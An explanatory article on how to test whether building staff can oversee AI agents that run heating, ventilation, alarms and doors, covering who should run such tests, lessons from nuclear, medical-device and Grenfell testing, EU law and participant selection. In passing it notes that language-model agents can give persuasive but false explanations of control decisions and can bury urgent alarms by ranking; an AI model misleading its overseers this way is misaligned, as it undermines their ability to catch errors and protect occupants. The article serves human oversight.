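# Human-factors testing for AI agents that supervise buildings: who tests, what to measure, and how to avoid pressuring approval

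## What does an AI agent that supervises a building do, and what do people do around it?

Large buildings such as office towers, hospitals and blocks of flats depend on automatic equipment for heating, cooling, ventilation, alarms and door locks. A building automation system, the network of sensors, controllers and operator screens, runs this equipment minute by minute, and a small staff monitors it. In 2026 several companies announced AI agents that read a building's data and propose or make changes through this system. The staff remain, but their job becomes approving what the agent proposes, correcting it when it is wrong and taking over when it fails. Human-factors testing checks whether they can do this by having representative users attempt realistic tasks on the system while an evaluator records what they notice, what they decide and how long they take.

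### From the sensor to the operator's screen

A sensor on the wall of a room reads 23 °C and sends the value to a controller, a small computer that usually sits near the equipment it runs. The controller compares the reading with its setpoint, the target value, say 21 °C. Because the room is too warm, the controller opens a valve on the chilled-water pipe or a damper (a movable flap in the air duct) and keeps adjusting it until the reading matches the setpoint.

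A tower has hundreds of these loops. A network joins their controllers to a server, which stores the readings, switches equipment on and off on a schedule and raises an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range. The operator, a person paid to run or watch the building, has a screen that shows floor plans with live temperatures, graphs and a list of alarms, and can type in new setpoints. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) describes nearly the same system for energy management, and adds that designers have often optimised such dashboards for experts, with little explanation beyond the data.

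Central control of this kind dates from the 1980s, when digital controllers let engineers watch and adjust a whole building from one place. Before that, people worked valves and windows by hand and set air conditioning through pneumatic controls (Wang, Shen and Mehmani, 2026, *A Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Framework for Human-Building Interaction via Programmatic Reasoning*). Most systems still follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, so PassiveLogic (2026), a company that sells an alternative, puts them at "Level 0" on a scale of autonomy.

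Buildings produce a lot of data that few people can read. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, point out that a building automation system records thousands of points under cryptic names that vary by vendor, while the knowledge an engineer needs to interpret them is in separate manuals and work orders. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) For example, an alarm might read "AHU-07 SAT HI", and someone who knows that air handling unit 7 serves a clinic will treat it differently from someone who doesn't.

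### What the agent adds

Many of the agents announced in 2026 use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their simplest job is to answer questions about the building. Wang and colleagues built such a system on Nantum AI, a commercial building platform, with data from more than 200 commercial buildings. When a user asks what time people start to arrive, the system finds the occupancy data, writes and runs a short program, and returns a chart with a sentence of text.

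Fault diagnosis is a step up from that. The agent compares readings, manuals and past repairs and names a likely cause, such as a stuck valve or a sensor that has drifted. Chorus AI, which Encycle (2026) launched in April, offers this diagnosis for air-conditioning units and recommends work orders, the written instructions that send a technician to a job. Other agents create the work orders themselves.

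Agents also rank alarms. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a pilot at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building of roughly 750,000 square feet. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said that 90% to 95% of the alarms in the building's security and access-control system were false, and that eight or nine people per shift cleared them. Honeywell trained a language model to separate real alarms from noise, and claims a reduction of up to 90% in unnecessary alerts. The two figures can't be read as a before and after, because the reduction is in alerts from the building automation system, while the false-alarm share is for the security system. Judging the reduction also requires knowing how many genuine alarms were removed along with the false ones.

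Finally, an agent can run part of the building, rather than only describe it, by changing setpoints. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* reports that staff at BrainBox AI, a Montréal company owned by Trane Technologies, showed reporters software that starts cooling early when the forecast is hot and cuts back a chiller when a crowd leaves.

### Three arrangements between agent and people

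The same agent can leave people with very different work, depending on what happens when they do nothing.

In the first arrangement, the agent only gives advice, such as reporting that a valve seems stuck. Nothing in the building changes until a person acts on the report. A person who ignores it misses the benefit of the advice but is no worse off than without the agent.

In the second, the agent acts after approval. It sends a person an approval request, which is a message requesting permission to take an action, and takes the action if the person says yes. If the person does nothing, the building still stays as it was. But the ease of approving is a hazard of its own, because saying yes now takes one tap, whereas following advice meant doing the work.

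In the third, the agent's change goes ahead unless someone notices it, judges it wrong and issues an override, a human command that takes precedence over the agent's. Not responding therefore counts as consent, even for someone who is asleep or on another floor.

Neubauer and colleagues use a four-level scale that matches this fairly well. The first level is advice on which a person decides, and the second is a product, such as code or a report, that a person reviews before execution. The other two levels cover autonomous action, one for low-risk matters such as comfort setpoints and occupancy flags, and one for high-risk matters such as emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler. This division is useful, but the stakes depend on the room as much as on the type of command. Being two degrees too warm is a nuisance in an office but may spoil medicines in a clinic's storeroom.

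A single product can span all three arrangements. Honeywell sells its agent platform, Forge Cognition, with manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) adds that operators set the level of control and can override it at any time. Testing needs to establish whether the right person can do so at the right moment, from wherever they are.

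### The people, and an invented tower to put them in

In an invented example, a twenty-storey building has a clinic at the bottom, offices above it and flats at the top. One engineer works there by day and one guard at night. A facility manager looks after this building and a few others from elsewhere, and a contractor maintains the controllers by remote login. The agent works under all three arrangements on the same day. It may change setpoints and rank alarms on its own, but it must ask before it changes a ventilation mode (for instance, from fresh to recirculated air) or a door schedule. When it diagnoses a fault, it drafts a work order, and the engineer decides whether to send it.

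| Person | Situation | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | On site by day, often away from the screen | Judge a proposal against the real state of the plant; find and reverse a wrong setpoint; run the plant with the agent off |
| Facility manager | Off site, responsible for several buildings | Decide what the agent may do alone; read the record of what it did; withdraw a permission |
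| Night guard | Alone, with little training in heating or ventilation | Tell an alarm that needs action now from one that can wait; refuse or defer a request; reach somebody who knows the plant |
| Remote contractor | Logged in from elsewhere, with many clients | See what the agent has changed before changing anything; keep a repair from being undone; know who is in the plant room |
| Occupant | In an office, a flat or a clinic bed | Report a problem and get an answer; adjust their own room within limits; get out through the doors |
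| Firefighter | Arrives with no login and no knowledge of the agent | Take control of fans and doors, and keep it |

These people want different information from a screen. Wang and colleagues wrote separate test questions for tenants, building engineers and management, assuming that a tenant asks about the temperature and a manager about emissions. They did not include a role for people who handle emergencies in the building. Vendors have started to design for that group. Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026) describes Honeywell's Incident Command, an application that shows emergency procedures, unit locations and live building data in one view.

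The guard has the hardest role in the invented tower. Permission to rank alarms lets the agent influence which faults get attention, even though ranking, unlike changing a setpoint, moves no valve. At three in the morning, the guard will probably look at the top of the list. If the agent has ranked a failed fan in the clinic fourteenth, it has in practice decided that nobody will deal with the fan before the engineer arrives.

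### How far deployment has gone

Little of the academic evidence comes from real buildings. Neubauer and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published from 2023 to March 2026, and coded the 66 that met their criteria. Almost half concern energy models of buildings, where an engineer can catch an error before anyone uses the result. Only four papers reached pilot level, meaning a short deployment in a real building with measured outcomes, and two of those four report the same deployment. None of the papers described sustained operation. Neubauer and colleagues rated 63 studies "research-only", three "near-term" and none "ready-now".

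Evidence was weakest for control, the use that matters most here, because 12 of 15 papers tested it only in simulation. In one exception, a programme called Office-in-the-Loop, Sawada and colleagues let a language model issue setpoints in a real office, using occupants' feedback as one of its inputs. They ran it for two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks and reported energy savings of 47.9%. No paper in the review gave a language model high-risk authority.

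The review reports its limits. One person did all the coding. The search covered a single index of English-language, peer-reviewed work and deliberately excluded preprints and vendor demonstrations, so the review cannot show what companies have installed.

Companies say they have installed a good deal more. Noda (2026), which sells software to owners of commercial property, announced in June an agent that finds faults, fixes them and verifies the financial effect "without requiring human intervention". It claims that one engineer can then oversee millions of square feet. In Commercial Observer's *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*, its chief executive put its portfolio at 1,200 buildings and 350 million square feet. These are vendor claims, and the wording varies from page to page. Elsewhere Noda writes that such platforms act without a person in the critical path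 "unless warranted", which is a large exception. Noda also writes that work orders are "executed" autonomously, but in many cases a technician must still be doing the work, because software cannot make physical repairs such as replacing a fan belt.

PassiveLogic made a similar announcement in July, claiming autonomous control in live buildings without constant tuning or manual intervention. BetaKit reports that Trane and BrainBox's network has more than 68,000 connected buildings. That figure does not show how many of them have software that acts alone. BrainBox's founder said he envisions agents that need no human intervention.

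Honeywell's case is the most instructive because its chief technology officer described less autonomy than its announcement did. In October Honeywell Technologies (2026) presented Forge Cognition as a platform whose agents can "autonomously coordinate actions" across a building's systems. Its chief technology officer, Venkatarayalu, told Lichtenberg that the autonomous mode was not switched on ("We have not opened up an autonomy right now") and that people would stay in the loop for probably two to three years. Honeywell and Nvidia have also identified, but not yet achieved, the widely reported energy saving of close to 10% at Voyager. Climate Control News lists six pilot sites, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University in the United States. In November Honeywell followed with EBI One, a control platform that uses Forge Cognition to inform operators'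 actions. It also announced a security suite for early 2027 with AI-weighted alarms, which it says will reduce alarm fatigue, where people respond less after too many alarms that needed no action.

These accounts suggest that in late 2026 the new language-model agents normally advise people or act with their approval, and that some temperature control already runs unattended but other unattended action is mostly still promised. That could change quickly, since Honeywell's third mode already exists and the customer will eventually decide when to turn it on.

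### Why the people who remain have a harder job

When an agent does more of the work, the work left for people may get harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, made this argument about automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and it has held up well enough that most writing on the subject still begins from it.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must handle the odd, rare and badly understood cases and also watch the machine. Operators build the skill for those cases by practicing on ordinary ones, which the machine now handles. An operator who takes over after months of watching is therefore out of practice just when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. People also watch poorly when almost nothing happens, because their attention fades. Bainbridge added that if designers installed the computer because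 it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to check whether a given decision is right. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which seldom needs help, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft, and some of her account applies only loosely to buildings. Rooms warm up over hours, so an engineer usually has time to think, and building engineers still work directly on pumps and filters whatever the software does. Smoke, a locked door or a problem with a clinic's air supply leaves less time. The night guard is in a worse position than the operators she described, because the guard never had the practice that automation took from them.

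Noda's figures work out to an average of about 290,000 square feet per building. An engineer who oversees three million square feet therefore has to know about ten buildings, and will deal with each one mainly when its agent is stuck.

### What human-factors testing tests

Most published tests of building agents measure accuracy, control performance or energy, which are worth knowing but don't show whether an engineer would spot the agent's mistake. He and Jazizadeh tested the accuracy of a prototype for homes with 120 questions and commands. It got 86% right on controlling devices, 77% on energy analysis and 49% on estimating costs. NIST (2026), the United States standards institute, has connected commercial control hardware to a simulated building so that researchers can compare the performance of control algorithms under repeatable conditions. The 47.9% figure from Office-in-the-Loop measures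 energy.

Wang and colleagues asked people to rate their system's answers, but 63.7% of the raters were researchers and only 9.1% were building operators or managers. The published percentages would fit a panel of eleven, in which case only one rater was an operator or manager. Rating an answer is also different from relying on it during a shift.

A human-factors test evaluates the person, the agent, the screen and the working conditions together, and its result applies to that combination. The test must include the person because of the kinds of errors that Neubauer and colleagues describe in their review. A language model can name the right fault for the wrong reason, recommend different things on different runs, or give an explanation of a control decision that is coherent and persuasive but false. They note that the false explanation is hard to detect without expertise in the field. Nobody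 appears to have published a human-factors validation of an agent that runs a whole building.

Suppose the agent in the invented tower asks at six every evening to switch the clinic's ventilation to recirculated air, because the clinic has closed. It is right on 29 evenings out of 30, but on the thirtieth the clinic is running a late vaccination session. An accuracy test records 29 correct proposals out of 30, and an energy test records a saving. A human-factors test shows the thirtieth request to the engineer, or to the guard who has just come on shift, and records whether they find out about the session before they press yes.

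## Who should run the tests, and who decides that the agent passes?

The evaluator decides whether to include the thirtieth evening in the test. An evaluator who wants the agent to pass can leave it out and test only on ordinary evenings, without falsifying anything. Whoever reads the results then decides separately whether the agent may start work and with which permissions. One company can do both jobs, and for building agents often nothing prevents this.

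The table compares five candidates. A commissioning provider is a firm that checks, usually for the owner, that new building systems work as the owner specified. (The trade also uses the term "commissioning agent", which is confusing next to an AI agent.)

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can reach | What it gains from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the agent works and how it has failed elsewhere | The model, its logs and earlier versions; the building only if the owner agrees | The sale, and a result to show the next customer |
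| Building owner | The building, its tenants and who is really there at night | Everything on site, including the staff; rarely the inside of the agent | Savings on energy and wages that may already be in the budget |
| Commissioning provider | How the plant should behave and how to write a test script; less often how to test people | Plant rooms, drawings and controllers during the project | A finished job and an owner who may hire it again |
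| Accredited laboratory | Test methods, and how rival products did | What the client sends it | A fee, and repeat business if the client is a vendor |
| Regulator | The law, and accidents across many buildings | Whatever the law lets it demand | No sale, but an end to an argument with industry |

The vendor knows the agent best and has the most to gain from its approval, so it has good reason to test early and often but is poorly placed to judge the final test. Outside evaluators still need the vendor's list of the agent's failures in other buildings, because nobody else has it.

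The owner, like the vendor, may want the agent to pass, even though the owner pays if the clinic's medicines spoil. By the time of the final test, the owner has signed a contract and may have budgeted for one fewer engineer. The manager who chose the agent is also unlikely to be the person working alone with it at night.

A laboratory could usefully compare six agents on the same test, but it couldn't reproduce a particular tower's guard, staffing and cryptic alarm names. No agency appears to approve supervising agents on human-factors grounds, so the table's regulator row is hypothetical for now.

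### Nuclear control rooms

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed procedures for this kind of test. The company applying for a licence runs the test, and NRC staff then review the plan and the results against NUREG-0711, the agency's review model for human factors. The last major test in the model is integrated system validation, in which operating crews work through scenarios on a simulator of the finished control room. The procedure is still current. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) refer to it for detailed reviews in the design guidelines the NRC published in January.

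Under the independence rule, members of the validation team must never have belonged to the design team, but they may work for the same organisation. This prevents people from assessing their own work, but it does little to protect them from pressure by a manager who oversees both teams and has a deadline to meet.

Other rules partly compensate for this. The applicant's plan must name the specific scenarios and the pass/fail measures, and the NRC won't accept a plan to work out the method later. Someone other than the original analyst must check the analysis, though this can again be a colleague. If crews miss a pass/fail criterion, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design can be accepted, and should normally check the fix with the same method that revealed the problem.

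NUREG-0711 also requires a stated basis for each criterion. The basis can be an engineering requirement, a comparison with an existing system, a norm drawn from many earlier systems, or expert judgement. Agents that supervise buildings are too new to have norms. The most useful basis is probably a comparison with how the same staff handle the same faults on the old building automation system without the agent. Expert judgement is the easiest basis to skew, particularly if the experts work for the vendor.

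The applicant must also write down how the test differed from real work. One of the NRC's examples is a lack of conflict between productivity and safety. In a simulated night shift, for instance, no tenant phones the guard to complain about the cold while an approval request is pending.

All this is too expensive for an agent that only dims corridor lights. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes the nuclear regulator's review process for advanced reactors, in which the depth of review depends on safety significance, novelty and how much the design relies on people. An owner could vary the depth of testing in the same way, and reserve the independent team for permissions such as changing the clinic's ventilation.

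### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves testing to the company that makes the product. In the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the manufacturer runs the validation test, defines success for each task beforehand and keeps its own employees out of the participant group except in rare cases. The agency encourages manufacturers to submit a draft of the protocol before testing. This safeguard takes little effort, since an objection is much easier to address before the test than after it.

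The guidance is strict, though not legally binding. If users make serious errors, a manufacturer can't respond by promising to fix the design in the next version, or by promising extra training without data showing that the training works. Serious errors may remain only if the manufacturer shows that reducing them further isn't practicable and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Building projects would gain a lot from the first rule, because software vendors can always promise a fix in the next release.

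The FDA revised this text in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the changes mainly concern definitions and documentation and leave the central framework intact.

A companion document, the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), changes more about who sees the results. It sorts submissions into three categories, and only the third includes a validation test, as agency staff explained at a July briefing. Manufacturers first judge which category applies to them. In a law-firm commentary, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, Lenz (2026) advises them to have their results ready anyway, because reviewers are likely to ask for them.

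One of the FDA's examples would apply poorly to buildings. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions, and the screen, users and labelling stay the same. The FDA puts this change in its lightest category, which requires only a short justification and summary. But when an agent supervises a building, a new model behind an identical screen may make different mistakes from the old one. If the old model's bad proposals were obviously bad and the new model's are rarer but well argued, the guard's job has become harder. A pass should therefore name the model version, and a change of model should at least prompt a decision about whether to retest.

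### Commissioning

Buildings already have a system of acceptance testing, called commissioning. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, sets minimum requirements for it in Standard 202 and recommends further measures in Guideline 0. Both are voluntary unless a jurisdiction adopts them. ASHRAE's *Addendum a to Guideline 0-2019* (2020) clarifies that the guideline covers new systems in existing buildings, and many agents will be installed in existing buildings. ASHRAE's handbook chapter *HVAC Commissioning* includes controls and life-safety systems among those that owners can have checked.

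ASHRAE (2023) requires that the commissioning provider "shall be an objective advocate of the Owner". The provider's team must have experience writing test scripts and evaluating results. The owner gives direction, reviews the work and accepts it. ACG (2019), an association of commissioning firms, adds that whoever leads the commissioning should report directly to the owner and have no ties to the firms that design, build or supply the project.

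Commissioning gives independence from the seller, but with a supervising agent, some of the pressure to approve comes from the owner. A commissioning provider can be both "objective" and the owner's "advocate" in a dispute over a contractor's faulty valve. Those roles conflict when the owner wants the agent running by winter in order to cut a night shift.

Commissioning also leaves a gap, because it verifies only that a building and its systems meet the owner's project requirements, a document that the owner approves. If that document lists only lower energy use and a working link to the controllers, the agent can pass without anyone watching a guard use it. An owner who wants that tested has to add a requirement such as "A guard working alone at night finds a failed clinic fan within ten minutes, even when the agent has ranked its alarm low." The commissioning provider can then test this,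 and will probably need a human-factors specialist on the team to do so.

Nuclear plants and medical devices have an outside reader who can refuse. In commissioning, the owner does the accepting.

### What the Grenfell Inquiry found about paid testing

Having a laboratory do the test doesn't remove the problem, and the building industry provides a well-documented example. In June 2017, a fire spread over the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. In its Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found systematic dishonesty among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation, including manipulation of fire tests.

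Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower. It wanted to sell a combustible foam for tall buildings, but its first large-scale wall test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, failed. The wall in the second test contained fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards, some placed where they helped it pass. BRE's test report did not mention the boards. The Inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit.

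Kingspan, a competitor, had a successful test in 2005 of one complete wall that included its insulation. The test covered only that wall as built, but Kingspan marketed the insulation for tall buildings in general and later sold a foam that differed from the one tested. Arconic, which made the panels, had poor fire results for one form of its panel and did not give them to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose certificates the industry trusted.

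The Inquiry partly blamed commercial dependence. It saw evidence that BRE had wanted to accommodate existing customers at the expense of rigour. It also found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between keeping its customers and investigating their products strictly.

The criticised bodies dispute or qualify much of this. Arconic's subsidiary denied that it had sold an unsafe product or misled any certifier. Kingspan acknowledged unacceptable failings in part of its British insulation business, but pointed out that the Inquiry had not found that these failings caused the fire. Celotex said tests after the fire showed that the wall system described in its marketing met the safety criteria. BRE had told the Inquiry that it did not know about the boards, and the BBA argued that manufacturers had withheld information from it.

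An inquiry into one disaster can't show how often laboratories give in to pressure, and testing how a wall burns differs from testing how a guard reads a screen. But the same methods could easily be used to manipulate tests of building agents. A vendor's technician could tidy up the alarm names in the test building the week before and leave this out of the report. A company could test its agent in one well-staffed office and advertise the pass as if it applied to hospitals, or run four tests and show customers only the best one.

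The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history and that certificates include all the supporting results. It also wanted a single construction regulator to take over testing and certification. The British government rejected giving the regulator this role in 2025, saying it would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator. Even though a regulator has no products to sell, it could end up checking its own work.

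### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, which will normally be the vendor, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
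- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what it produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, here the owner, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An evaluator could turn most of these requirements into test tasks. Article 14 does not set a pass mark or a number of participants.

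The Act classes relatively few building functions as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that serves as a safety component of a lift is also high-risk, because the Act covers safety components of products that European product law already requires an outside body to assess.

Whether the boiler or switchboard of a single building counts as "supply" is less clear. The entry's heading is critical infrastructure, which the Act defines through another law as something necessary for an essential service. That suggests a district heating network or a substation, whereas an ordinary tower's boiler is closer to using the supply than providing it. But the Act's preamble gives fire-alarm controls in cloud-computing centres as an example of a safety component, so equipment inside a single building isn't automatically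 excluded. For the invented tower, comfort heating is probably outside the high-risk list and a safety component of the lift is probably inside it. The clinic's ventilation, arguably the most dangerous thing the agent handles, doesn't obviously fit any entry. A court or the European Commission could read the text differently.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as heating supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Late standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay in November 2025. At that time, the standard that covers human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft at CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. A vendor that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only after the EU has cited the final version in its Official Journal.

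Even then, the Act lets providers of safety components in heating and electricity supply carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A vendor could therefore meet its legal duties without anyone else ever having tested whether people can oversee its agent.

### How pressure reaches an honest evaluator

Most pressure to sign off is more ordinary than what happened at BRE. The final test takes place when the opening date is public and everyone else has finished. The evaluator knows the project manager and would like the next contract. Nobody asks for a false result, but the evaluator writes "found the override after a prompt" instead of "failed to find the override", which makes the problem sound like a training matter.

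Testers can bias results without realising it. The NRC warns that testers who expect a design to do well may give participants subtle cues or score them more favourably than an objective observer would, so it asks applicants to train test staff about this bias. Participants also feel pressure, which calls for different precautions.

The easiest protection is to fix the pass criteria before testing begins. The evaluator writes down which errors fail the agent and leaves a dated copy with somebody outside the project, such as the insurer. Then nobody can look at the results and reclassify a serious error, such as approving recirculated air during a vaccination session, as minor. The criteria could still be too lenient from the start, so an outsider should review them before the first participant arrives, as the FDA offers to do with draft protocols.

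The evaluator should be paid the same amount, at the same time, whether the agent passes or fails. Construction contracts often pay on milestones, and if the milestone is "system accepted", a failed test delays the evaluator's payment. Even with a flat fee, an evaluator may still favor a pass in the hope of future work. An owner with forty buildings has a lot of future work to offer, so it may help to let the insurer or a tenants' body choose the evaluator.

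Testers should have the right to publish their results, so that the vendor can't withhold unfavorable ones. The contract can give the vendor a few weeks to correct factual errors and remove security details, such as the door schedule, but not a veto. The right to publish should cover every completed test, including failures, since otherwise the vendor can pay for several tests and release only the most favorable.

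One named person should have the power to refuse approval, and the project manager should not be able to overrule them. This person's bonus can't depend on the energy savings. Naming one person matters because a committee can end up approving the agent without any member having decided to. If the owner's board goes ahead after a refusal, it should have to put that decision in writing.

These four measures cost little compared with a chiller. No published trial seems to have tested them on building agents, so the case for them rests on the failures elsewhere.

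### Outsiders who don't know the building

A serious objection to independence is that outsiders know the building less well. They don't know that one sensor has read two degrees high since a repair, or that the guard leaves the desk at two to check the loading bay. An independent evaluator might write a good test of the wrong hazards, whereas the building's engineer would have thought of the late vaccination session straight away.

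A mixed team solves most of this problem. The engineer, a guard and someone from the clinic list what could go wrong, and the vendor adds the agent's known failures. The outside evaluator picks from this list, adds other cases, and keeps the selection secret so that nobody can coach the staff. Outsiders also brief the participants and score what they do. A vendor technician can be on call to keep the software running, but doesn't take part in the scoring. The main drawback is the time this takes, and a small owner may only be able to do it for the few permissions that could lead to someone being hurt.

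The evaluator then reports the results, and the named person decides on each permission separately. In the invented tower, the results might support letting the agent change office setpoints on its own, but also show that guards approve recirculated air without checking whether the clinic is empty. The owner can then let the agent control the office setpoints but only advise on clinic ventilation. The vendor may reply that its next release will show the clinic's bookings beside the request. That could well solve the problem, but finding out would require testing the new release with guards who haven't seen the test before.

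## Who should take part in the tests?

If an evaluator recruits the three most experienced guards, all fluent in the language of the alarm list, and tests them at eleven in the morning, the evaluator will learn little about how an agency guard would perform when covering the desk on a Sunday night. Readers would miss this difference if the report described the participants only as "guards".

### Starting from the tasks

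Job titles are a poor guide to recruiting, because someone can matter to a task without ever logging in to the agent. It works better to start from the critical tasks, meaning the user tasks that could cause serious harm if somebody does them wrongly or not at all. For each one, the evaluator writes down who has to notice the problem, who decides what to do and who acts. For the invented tower, the list might begin like this:

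| Critical task | Who must notice | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fresh air running while the clinic is in use | Clinic nurse; whoever receives the agent's request | Engineer by day, guard by night | The same person, by refusing |
| Deal with a failed clinic fan that the agent has ranked low | Guard | Guard, then the engineer at home | Engineer |
| Reverse a door schedule that shuts residents in | Resident at the door | Guard | Guard |
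| Stop the agent from restarting a fan during a repair | Remote contractor, engineer | Engineer in the plant room | Contractor, by remote login |
| Keep the clinic's medicines from overheating | Clinic nurse | Engineer or facility manager | Engineer |
| Get people out and clear the smoke in a fire | Residents, patients, guard | Fire officer | Firefighters, guard, residents |

Most lists of the agent's users would leave out the nurse, who may be the only person who knows about the late vaccination session. A test of the first task therefore needs both a nurse and a guard, and some way for one to reach the other. The list also includes an engineer who is asleep at home with a phone by the bed and has to wake up before making any judgement.

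Each person in the table represents a group to recruit from. Within each group, the evaluator varies whatever could affect how well someone does the task, usually knowledge, role, language, disability and stress.

The tests should include people who occasionally cover for the usual approver. When the engineer is on holiday, for example, approval requests may go to the facility manager, who reads them on a phone between meetings about other buildings.

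### Knowledge of the plant and of AI

Guards differ most obviously in how long they have worked in the building, from years to less than a week. Some engineers ran the plant before the agent arrived, while others have only worked beside it. Participants also differ in a second kind of knowledge, AI literacy, which includes knowing how to question an AI system and judge its answers.

One experiment on a related task found almost no effect of either. Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, asked 85 people to play the owner of a house in Austin, Texas, and find the five changes in habits that would cut its energy bills the most. The researchers loaded two months of a real home's electricity data into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and participants could question the model for as long as they liked.

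Participants had rated their own knowledge of home energy and their experience with AI tools beforehand. Jung and colleagues split both scores at the median to make four groups: 28 people low on both, 24 with low energy knowledge and high AI literacy, 12 with high energy knowledge and low AI literacy, and 21 high on both. They compared the groups on 20 measures, including the number of conversation turns, the length of the prompts, how far participants weighed up the model's suggestions, and how well their conclusions matched a list prepared in advance.

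Only one measure differed significantly, the share of the five target appliances that people identified (p = .037). The two groups with high AI literacy identified 77% and 76% of them, and the two with low AI literacy identified 69% and 63%. Energy knowledge made no detectable difference (p = .446). One passage in the paper reverses the AI-literacy result, but the table and conclusion both show the more AI-literate groups ahead. Even this result is fragile, because there were 20 comparisons and about one in 20 will fall below p = .05 by chance when groups don't really differ.

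Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may act as equalisers between experts and novices, but their experiment doesn't support the conclusion that a guard can supervise the agent as well as an engineer can.

The task was advice about a home, where a mistake would slightly raise the bill, and nobody had to catch a dangerous error. Participants rated their own knowledge on questions about things like paying utility bills and understanding appliances, so "high" probably meant a well-informed householder rather than somebody who can run a chiller. They also couldn't see the raw data, so even a real expert couldn't have checked the model's calculations against it. With only 12 people in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Jung and colleagues themselves cite earlier research on other tasks in which experts adjusted their trust to a system's performance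 while novices kept relying on it too much.

Three conversations that they describe in detail suggest when knowledge might start to matter. One participant, who scored low on both AI literacy and energy knowledge, typed very little but got 80% of the reference answers because the model did well unaided. Another had high AI literacy but little energy knowledge. The model's recommendations didn't fit its own analysis of the data, but this participant kept asking follow-up questions without challenging them and got 20%. A third, who scored high on both, rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, explained which temperatures would be uncomfortable, proposed ceiling fans and got 100%. The researchers picked these cases for their contrast, so they only illustrate the possibility that knowledge matters.

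Ignorance does no harm when the agent is right, so a test of whether knowledge matters needs planted errors, which are wrong proposals or missed faults the evaluator adds on purpose. Participants must have access to the readings that would reveal these errors. The test also needs a better measure of knowledge than self-rating. For example, the evaluator could show each guard a simple diagram of the clinic's ventilation and ask what happens to the air when the outside damper closes.

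### The languages people use in the building

A guard who knows a building well may still misread an alarm in a second language. Matsuda, Maeda and Sato (2000), in *A study of how to feed disaster information to non-native Japanese speakers*, measured how large this problem can be among 36 foreign students in Japan who could manage simple everyday conversation in Japanese. Nine students heard five items of earthquake news in the wording that NHK, the national broadcaster, had used after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The other 27 heard versions in simplified Japanese. The two groups had scored about the same on a listening test beforehand. The students who heard NHK's wording answered 29.3% of the questions about the news correctly, compared with 90.7% for those who heard simplified Japanese.

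The gap is so large partly because the simplified versions differed in several ways at once. They used more common words and shorter sentences, and the speaker read them at about half the normal speed with longer pauses. Sometimes the content changed too. One original item described residents who came home, failed to notice gas and started new fires, whereas the simplified item told listeners not to use a flame and to open the window. We can't tell from the experiment how much the wording alone contributed. A later project that included the same three researchers tested 90 foreign students with announcements and signs. According to KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, those students understood the simplified instructions 1.3 times better than instructions in ordinary Japanese, a much smaller gain.

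Simplified messages need testing too. In the 2000 experiment, the weakest simplified item scored 75.9%. Matsuda and colleagues traced the problem to a phrase meaning "buildings that look about to collapse" and revised it. A native speaker would probably not have spotted the problem. Engineers write manuals in a simplified English with about 900 approved words and a set of writing rules, but *Warnings and Multilingual Audiences*, a literature review, reports that research on whether it improves comprehension is still limited.

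The evaluator should ask staff and residents which languages they want to read in an emergency, because guesses can be wrong. In a survey of foreigners living in Tokyo, 41.3% wanted information in easy Japanese and 35.9% wanted English, according to Jiji Press' *Easy Japanese in Focus as Way to Deliver Info to Foreigners* (2026). If a tower's residents speak fifteen languages, the evaluator can't test every message in all of them and should first test the languages of anyone who may have to do a critical task with nobody nearby to translate, such as the night guard.

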